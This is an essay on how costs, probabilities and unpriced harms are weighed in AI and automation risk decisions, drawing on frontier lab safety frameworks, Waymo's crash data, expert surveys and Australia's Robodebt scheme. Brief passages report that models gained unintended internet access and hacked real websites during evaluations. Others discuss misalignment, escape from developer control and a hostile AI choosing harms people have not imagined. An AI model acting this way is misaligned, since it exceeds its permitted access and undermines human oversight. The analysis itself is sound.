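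Anthropic had changed the threshold two weeks earlier. In April it applied to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams create weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic said then that many models already met that description if it was read literally, and that it would probably revise the wording. On 26 May it narrowed the threshold to models that can substitute for scarce, world-class experts. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, but that the unfiltered model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds close to the old threshold. Anthropic had given its reasons for the change in advance, and it added new biology filters anyway. But a threshold offers less protection if the company bound by it can change it shortly before a release.

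### A cost-benefit test without figures

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concludes that the company's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". In the summary, the company rates each of the four risks as low or very low, then cites the benefit of "keeping our company in position" to do useful things in three areas: beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical, and informing the world about AI. These are mostly benefits of having Anthropic among the leading developers. They are harder to price than hours saved or illnesses treated, and the company is not a neutral judge of them.

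Anthropic does some expected-value arithmetic in one footnote, reasoning that if sabotage by AI models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm of sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. The ratio is right, but calculating the size of the expected harm also requires a starting probability. A 50% rise adds 0.5 percentage points to a 1% risk, but only 0.005 points to a risk of 1 in 10,000.

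The next report, in August, came closer to the method. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic defined the risk from misalignment as the total expected harm that its safeguards do not prevent, and split it into three factors:

Risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

With invented values of 1 in 100, $100 billion and 1 in 10, the expected harm is $100 million. Mowshowitz accepts the equation as accounting but doubts that it is useful, because he does not know how anyone would calculate it. Anthropic again gave its result in words, raising its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A news story carried by Webull reports that the company still considered the cost-benefit test passed.

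Without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell how close the test came to failing. Suppose "very low" means 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" means 1 in 1,000. For the example system in the first section, going from "very low" to "low" turns a net benefit of $35 million into a net cost of $55 million.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's case that the risk from automated research was very low and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. In August, it became public that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The February report had listed real-time filters among the safeguards that kept the risk from known weapons very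 low. Mowshowitz adds that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review.

The two lapses illustrate the warning from Ord and colleagues that a safety argument may itself be flawed, though neither shows that a catastrophe was close. Anthropic's February rating depended on a safeguard that was partly switched off, and the people who wrote the rating apparently did not know this.

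### OpenAI prepares for a "Critical" model

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in an upcoming model called Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, began monitoring the model's actions and reasoning, and planned outside tests. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing Astra's release.

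Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to. OpenAI's policy does have a threshold for cyberattacks, and the company tightened its controls because of preliminary tests, before it knew whether Astra had crossed that threshold. OpenAI wrote that such models should help defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them, but its announcement did not quantify that benefit or the harm from attacks.

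A Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards but does not forbid release, so much depends on how often people get past those safeguards. The critique of OpenAI's framework predicts that small-scale misuse will come to light before large-scale misuse, while the developer can still withdraw the model. This is reassuring if the model runs on the developer's own computers, nobody steals it, and the first serious attack is small.

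### Counting only the added risk

Companies often defend a release by arguing that a new model adds little danger if criminals can already get similar help from another one. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis, and the idea appears in all three frameworks. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind has likewise said that whether it adopts some protections may depend on whether others do.

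The reasoning is sound within limits, since cost-benefit analysis compares an action with what would happen otherwise. Even when small additions sum to a large risk, the decisions behind them can still be right. Suppose ten companies each release a system that adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster and produces $45 million in other net benefits. Together they add about $100 million in expected losses and $450 million in benefits, so society still has an expected net gain.

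The result changes if the ten systems serve the same customers. The tenth chatbot may be worth very little to people who already have nine. If all ten together produce only $60 million in benefits, society loses $40 million a year. So a company that counts only the risk it adds should also leave out any benefit its customers would have got from a rival.

A harder problem arises when each company assumes the other will release its model. For example, two companies might have similar models, either of which would give attackers most of what they need, and the second would add a little more.

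| Who releases | Yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster | Expected loss | Other net benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $0 | −$1 million |
| One | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $45 million | −$55 million |
| Both | 1.1 in 1,000 | $110 million | $90 million | −$20 million |

If one company is going to release, its rival raises the total from minus $55 million to minus $20 million by releasing too. Each can truthfully cite the other's release to justify its own, even though society would be better off if both held back. If each expected the other to hold back, the same test would favor holding back. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible wherever the first release causes most of the harm.

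Anthropic partly guards against this trap by also assessing "absolute" risk in its Risk Reports, defined as the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the example, that assessment would show the $20 million loss. If a marginal argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the company must describe its competitors and the benefits of continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. These checks on the argument are useful, but they still allow a release when the absolute risk is high.

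### The cost of holding back

The companies reply that restraint by one developer may make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In the table above, a company that stays out while its rival releases leaves society $35 million worse off.

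The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version dropped that unilateral commitment.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what rivals would do. Anthropic fears that if one developer pauses, others will race ahead without strong safeguards, but it concedes in the policy that this has not yet happened. It did have good reason to expect competition. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June, predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra about two months later. But OpenAI also slowed down when it saw the danger, which suggests that a rival's behaviour is not entirely fixed.

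The policy does commit Anthropic to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then wait until it has made a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A single plausible competitor is enough to remove this obligation.

Withholding a model from customers does not remove all of its risk. Axios reports that Anthropic has no current plans to release a stronger system called Model 2, which Mowshowitz says is for internal use. The company can still lose control of such a model or have it stolen, while the public gets few of the direct benefits. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability.

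### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

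California's two limits, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, are fairly consistent, since 50 deaths come to $710 million at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life. Both are far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which refers to thousands of deaths, so a disaster that killed 60 people would count in California but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic uses California's limits for legal compliance and its own broader, non-numerical definition for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

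SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report summaries of their risk assessments, including those for models they use only internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, and it does not forbid a release because the risk is too high, so each company chooses how much risk its framework allows.

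The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further on the decision to deploy. Developers who sign it must define in advance what systemic risks they will accept, using measurable levels and a safety margin. They may go ahead only if the risks meet that standard. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of control. Signatories must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but the estimate may be qualitative. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. As in California, the developer writes the standard, but it must also justify that standard to a regulator and stop if the risks don't meet it.

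### Government agencies as users

Public agencies mostly buy or adapt AI, and their severe failures are more likely to involve a wrongly refused benefit or a malfunctioning safety system. In the United States, they follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets special rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Examples include systems that help run dams, power grids or medical devices.

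Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions, plan how to reduce the risks, and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on the public, and its costs. Someone independent of the development team must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal.

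The memorandum comes closer to requiring a cost-benefit analysis than the company frameworks do, because agencies must cover benefits, costs and harms in one document. Its appeals and monitoring rules also suit failures made up of many individual errors, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. But it does not require agencies to estimate the probability of a rare severe failure or to multiply that probability by the loss. An agency whose software controls a dam's floodgates could therefore comply in full by measuring the software's ordinary errors carefully and describing, in a sentence or two, the failure that would flood a town. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical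 operations.

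## Where do the probabilities come from when there is little history?

The simplest way to get a probability is to count past failures. If a machine has failed 20 times in 10,000 uses, its base rate of failure is 1 in 500, and an analyst can use that figure in the calculation. AI companies rarely publish probabilities of severe harm, partly because they have almost nothing to count. Driverless cars are the exception because human drivers crash often, and insurers and the police have recorded those crashes for decades, so analysts can compare a driverless car's crash rate with that of human drivers.

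### Counting miles

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. An analyst who has seen no fatal crashes can still ask how large p might be, and the usual convention is to rule out any value that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but has little reason to think it is below 1 in 1,000.

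*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

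The other tests they considered take longer:

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

Checking the injury rate takes far fewer miles because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. The 275 million miles in the first row is enough only if there are no deaths over that distance. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

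### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost exactly the distance in the first row. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million miles without a driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of an 82% reduction. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

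Those are the company's own numbers, but outsiders have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Over 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, warns that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, so the finding that Waymos crash less often is more reliable than the exact percentage.

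Insurance claims offer another check, because they depend less on which crashes a company or the police choose to record. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims involving human drivers. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. There were only two injury claims, compared with 26 expected from the baseline. Two is a small number to rely on, but a count that low would be rare if the true average for that many miles were above about six, so the reduction in injury claims is probably at least three quarters.

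There is still little data on deaths. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, and the rate may be different on the city streets where Waymo mostly drives. Waymo's cars have also been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human benchmark includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include such cases.

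### Failures that reach the whole fleet

The rule of three treats each mile as a separate trial. That is reasonable for ordinary crashes, but a faulty software update or a cyberattack, which Kalra and Paddock mention as a serious new crash risk, could affect every car at once. A year of service or a software update is a better unit for such failures than a mile, but there have been far fewer of those. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. After six years without a fleet-wide disaster, the upper bound on the yearly chance of one is still 39% at 95% confidence. (The shortcut 3/n gives 50%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials.) If the company had released 60 major updates without a disaster, the upper bound would be about 5% per update.

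Nobody seriously believes the risk is that high, but the reasons for a lower estimate have to come from evidence other than the mileage, such as how the company tests its updates and who can send them.

A fleet driving 200 million miles a year would have about 2.2 deaths a year at the rate for human drivers. Even if driverless cars avoided all of them, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 that a hacked update kills 220 people would cancel the saving, because the expected deaths are also 2.2 a year. An excellent crash record is compatible with a chance above or below 1 in 100, so it can't establish whether the fleet would save lives on balance.

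Chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. If a model answers a billion questions without contributing to a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a billion per question. At a billion questions a day, that bound still allows three disasters a day.

### Building a disaster from its parts

When a whole system's failures are too rare to count, engineers count the failures of its parts. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975. That study used fault trees, which are diagrams that work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. It also used event trees, which work forwards from the first fault and branch according to whether each safeguard holds.

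Suppose the AI software that controls a dam's floodgates has a 1-in-100 chance each year of opening them by mistake, and the operator misses such a mistake one time in 50. A mistake causes a flood only if the operator misses it, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities and gets 1 in 5,000. If attackers could also open the gates, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the analyst adds that probability and gets a total of about 3 in 10,000.

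Researchers have begun to adapt this for AI misuse. One method that Jackson and colleagues describe starts with historical data on, say, a type of cyberattack: how often criminals try it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how far an AI model with a given test score would change each figure, and a computer runs the chain many times to produce a range for yearly damage. A rival method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading into it. It can include the defenders' countermeasures and take in new evidence as it arrives. (Several of the paper's authors helped develop one method or the other.)

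Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can understate the risk when success at those steps has a common cause. If each of four steps succeeds 10% of the time, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through all four. But an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it, so an attacker who passes the first step may be more likely to pass the others. If the chance at each of the other steps rises to 50%, the overall chance is 1 in 80. Most current risk models still assume that the steps are independent, because describing the links takes a lot of data, and the number of possible pairs rises from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

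A tree also includes only the branches that someone thought of. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still settle some decisions. The example system in the first section is not worth deploying if its yearly chance of disaster is above about 1 in 2,200, so a lower bound of 1 in 1,000 would rule it out. A lower bound of 1 in 10,000 would not settle the decision, because the true chance could still be above or below 1 in 2,200.

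### When the analysis is likelier to fail than the system

If the engineers at the dam add enough safeguards to their tree, they can make its answer as small as they like. The correction from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg in the first section sets a limit on how far anyone should believe them. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, the true probability can't be lower than the part that comes from mistakes:

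P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the tree now gives a yearly flood chance of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that it omits something important and the yearly chance is really 1 in 100. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a flood, a thousand times the engineers' figure. Another safeguard might lower the tree's estimate to 1 in a billion, but the total would stay at about 1 in 10,000 unless the safeguard also worked against whatever the engineers had missed.

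Experts do make such mistakes. Ord and his co-authors cite Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

Adding a second analysis can help more than refining the first. If two teams each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The lower limit in the dam example then falls to 1 in a million. In practice, the gain is usually smaller because teams read the same papers and use the same data. The AI risk workshop also favoured using several models with different assumptions. Decision-makers can be more confident in results the models agree on, and can use the disagreements to find which assumptions matter. Two models may give very different totals for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard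 first.

It is hard to choose P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong. For the dam, an engineer might look at how often other dams have flooded towns. Frontier models have no such record, and choosing 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 makes the result a hundred times smaller. The argument is therefore a strong reason to distrust a very small probability, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

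### Asking 272 experts

Analysts who have neither a record nor a trustworthy tree often ask experts. In each round of the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

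The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts estimated harm only for those they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 people for each risk. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a civilisation. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations carry on as usual, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of catastrophe for four of the risks:

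| Risk | Business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Practical efforts reduced that number to five, but the chance stayed above 5% for every risk.

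These figures are hard to use in an expected-value calculation because the definition of catastrophe covers such a wide range of losses. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the $100 billion financial threshold. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe is therefore an expected loss of $21.5 billion if the loss is $100 billion, but about $3 trillion if a million people die. An analyst also can't add up the 24 percentages, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could make others more likely.

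The estimates may also be too high. The participants specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap comes from the tournaments' much stricter definition, 800 million deaths instead of one million, but it isn't clear from the study how much. The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, only describes how far the average might move with a different group of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

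Comparing the two scenarios may be more useful than either set of percentages. The panel thought that affordable measures would remove nearly half the risk from dangerous capabilities. Even this comparison is imprecise, because the researchers did not specify the measures and each expert may have pictured a different policy.

Better experts are hard to find. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and they were unsure whether skilled general forecasters could substitute for such people. Some researchers use language models to simulate experts, which is cheap, and in some studies the models' answers have been close to those of people. But this method relies on AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are, and nobody can yet check their answers against real catastrophes.

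### Writing the disaster first

A survey can only cover the risks on its list. Carpenter and colleagues propose to lengthen the list by writing detailed stories about disasters that have not happened and then pricing them as an insurer would. They call this "dark speculation", and they build it on the compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which losses arrive at random:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

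X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If disasters arrive at an average rate of λ a year and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. This assumes that ξ is finite, which is not true for some fat-tailed distributions. The variance, which measures how much the yearly loss varies, is λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of a single loss.

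Suppose an AI system has had two incidents a year that cost $5 million each, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. Someone then describes a possible $100 billion disaster, and underwriters give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. This adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, making it 11 times as large. The standard deviation rises even more, from about $7 million to about $3.2 billion, because it is calculated from the squares of the losses.

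Carpenter and colleagues use separate processes of this kind for observed events, imagined events and events not yet imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the not-yet-imagined class to the imagined class, and if the event happens it moves to the observed class. Someone who relies on past losses may still notice some imagined disasters in passing. If the chance of noticing one is π, their estimate falls short by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. When π is 1 in 4, the average shortfall in the example is $75 million a year.

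In one story, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and contaminates New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people. Writers would hand a story like this to a separate group of underwriters, who would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would publish the result and commission the next story.

The separation protects the probability estimates from the writers' alarm. A writer who has spent weeks making a catastrophe believable is poorly placed to judge how likely it is, while an underwriter can read the story and answer "almost never". In the model, this works only if underwriters become more sceptical as the imagined disasters get bigger. If they share the writers' fears, a single exaggerated scenario could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban the technology, and an analyst who had never heard the story might make a better decision.

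The proposal is weakest on probabilities. Its main precedent is the US terrorism insurance exercise, in which insurers estimate how much they would lose from a specified attack but not how likely the attack is. Adding detail to a scenario also makes that exact event less probable. A bomb on one street corner at 11 o'clock on one Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to price every attack of that general kind. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their model spreads attacks evenly at random, whereas real attacks tend to cluster after someone finds a new weakness. They add that a hostile AI system might choose exactly the harms that people have not imagined.

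Actuaries can test a flood model against past floods, but no such record exists for checking these estimates, and an AI risk model is supposed to help prevent the events that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they do, and compare the result with the risk model's figure for that step of an attack. A real attack might still fail or succeed for other reasons, but at least one of the model's figures would have some evidence behind it.

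### Forecasts of extinction

With human extinction, even a partial check of this kind is hard to design. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on forecasts of extinction risk at all. They wrote that a probability can come from similar past cases, from a well-tested theory or from someone's judgement. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases, and no theory predicts it in the way that physics predicts the path of an asteroid, so any estimate of its probability has to come from judgement.

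Some forecasters have excellent records on elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill carries over to very rare events, because nobody can measure it there. By the rule of three, confirming that events a forecaster rates at 1 in 10,000 really are that rare would take about 30,000 such questions in which the event never happened. A forecaster could therefore overstate every tail risk tenfold and still keep a good reputation.

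Forecasters also disagree. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

The main reply, from Phillips-Robins, is that every decision implies a probability anyway. For example, the $20 million safety rule from the first section is worth its cost if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,500. An official who refuses to estimate that chance but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

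Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as better defences against cyberattacks, which are useful whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. This answers the reply for cheap measures with other benefits, but not for an expensive measure whose only benefit is a lower risk of extinction, such as a long halt to AI development. The decision to adopt such a measure depends on how probable extinction is.

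In those cases their criticism applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody can show that 3% is a sound estimate, nobody can show that one in a million is either. A government therefore has equally weak evidence whether it restricts AI because of the first figure or permits it because of the second.

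## How are harms without a market price counted?

To calculate an expected loss, an analyst needs a value for the harm as well as its probability. Deaths have a standard value, the value of a statistical life, but many of the other harms that automated systems cause do not. A system can expose private information, reject job applicants because of their race, or accuse innocent people of fraud. The victims may also suffer distress and a loss of dignity, and when a government runs the system, people may lose trust in public institutions. None of these harms has a market price, so an analyst has to infer a value indirectly or leave the harm out of the total.

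### Four ways to infer a price

The most direct method is a survey. If a million people say they would each pay $5 a year to keep their location private, the analyst values that privacy at $5 million a year. But people usually ask for much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the analyst has to decide whether people already own their privacy or must buy it. Poor people also can't offer much, so someone on welfare who dreads a false accusation of fraud may be able to pay only a few dollars to avoid it.

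Economists can instead infer a harm's value from people's choices, as they do with wages in dangerous jobs. For privacy, they might compare the prices of two similar apps, one of which sells its users' data. This works only if buyers understand the difference and have a choice. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) for a set of draft rules cites research suggesting that biases make people poor judges of privacy risks. Sometimes there is no choice to observe, as when a welfare applicant has no say in which software the government uses.

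Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year with an illness as less. If a year with depression counts as 0.7 and a faulty system leaves 10,000 people depressed for a year, they lose 3,000 quality-adjusted life years in total, or $300 million at an assumed $100,000 each. The method covers distress that amounts to an illness but gives no value to the wrong itself, so a woman whom an employer rejects because of her race loses nothing on this scale if she stays well.

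Courts also put prices on such harms when they award damages to real victims. The size of an award depends on what the victims can prove, who is legally responsible, and how much each side is willing to risk at a trial, as well as on the harm itself. Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates how much these other factors matter.

### Robodebt's promised savings

Robodebt was an automated system that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. It applied a fixed rule and involved no machine learning. The system took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each one. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the government recorded a debt.

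Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lived on welfare for the second half and truthfully reported no income. Averaging the earnings over the whole year gives an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on welfare.

Officials had evidence of this problem before the scheme began, so Robodebt was not a small risk that happened to come true. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from 2014, in which just over 95% of the debts officials calculated by averaging differed from those they worked out by hand. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed.

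*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving a second settlement with the victims, quotes the inquiry's account of the original proposal. Ministers expected the welfare package containing the proposal to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Later budgets expanded the scheme and raised the target.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
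| Savings promised in 2015 for the whole package | A$1.7 billion |
| Savings budgeted for Robodebt up to 2021–22 | A$4.77 billion |
| Savings delivered | A$406 million |
| Cost of setting up, running and closing the scheme | A$971 million |
| Net cost to the government, as of 2023 | A$565 million |
| Unlawful debts, claimed from about 433,000 people | At least A$1.76 billion |
| Money recovered from about 381,000 of them | A$751 million |
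| First settlement (2021) | A$112 million |
| Second settlement (2026) | Up to A$548.5 million |

The inquiry calculated the net cost before the second settlement, which raises the government's loss to about A$1.1 billion. The government also had to give up the debts. At a press conference on the day the inquiry reported, Minister Shorten said the government had refunded or written off A$1.7 billion (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

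The cabinet proposal did not mention averaging or any legal risk, and it stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. Government lawyers had already advised that debts calculated this way might not be lawful. The promised savings therefore left out the possible cost of refunds, compensation and legal fees. Officials had also overestimated the number and size of the debts they would find, and they had to hire many extra staff when the online system failed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind such estimates and show them to the finance department.

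The proposal counted only the effect on the government's budget, so even with better assumptions it would not have been a cost-benefit analysis. Recovering an overpayment moves money from a welfare recipient to the treasury, which does not in itself make society richer. An analysis for society as a whole would have set the A$1.7 billion gain against a similar loss to recipients. It would then have subtracted the cost of staff and computers, the time recipients spent looking for old payslips, and their distress. The inquiry found that officials had given remarkably little thought to how the scheme would affect recipients.

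### Putting a price on the suffering

The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. It knew of a third death that appeared to result from one of the scheme's letters and was confident there had been others. The welfare agency could not say how many, and the inquiry doubted that anyone could collect reliable figures. Without a count of the deaths, analysts could not have used a value of a statistical life to calculate their total cost.

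Many other recipients described anxiety, shame and a loss of faith in government. The net cost of A$565 million that the inquiry reported includes none of these harms. According to a passage the prime minister read out at the press conference, the wider costs to society were real, but the inquiry had not tried to measure them.

Beach called the suffering "immeasurable" and wrote that no amount of money could be adequate compensation. The judge still had to decide whether particular amounts were fair. People who had paid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without further proof, and most others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone who wants more can ask for an individual assessment, capped at A$20,000 for distress and similar losses and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

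Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), a claim for psychiatric illness needs supporting material from a medical practitioner. A bereaved relative must show that the debt contributed to the death and that the death contributed to their own recognised psychiatric illness, so ordinary grief does not qualify. One objector pointed out that many victims had been too poor to seek medical help at the time and so had no records. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual payments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

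These amounts are a poor measure of the harm. The judge accepted the limits partly because the fund was finite. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share, less than a third of those who received unlawful debts. The second settlement added A$475 million in compensation to the first settlement's A$112 million, bringing the total to A$587 million, although most of the suffering had happened before either. The first settlement was essentially interest on money the government had wrongly taken. By the second, the inquiry had published documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care, which supported a much stronger claim.

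No court award covers the damage to institutions. The inquiry found that two departments had deceived the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government, and so missed one of the best chances to end the scheme. Australia's anti-corruption watchdog later found that a former deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct through her part in the deception, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. A less effective Ombudsman harms everyone who might need one, but few of them could prove a loss in court.

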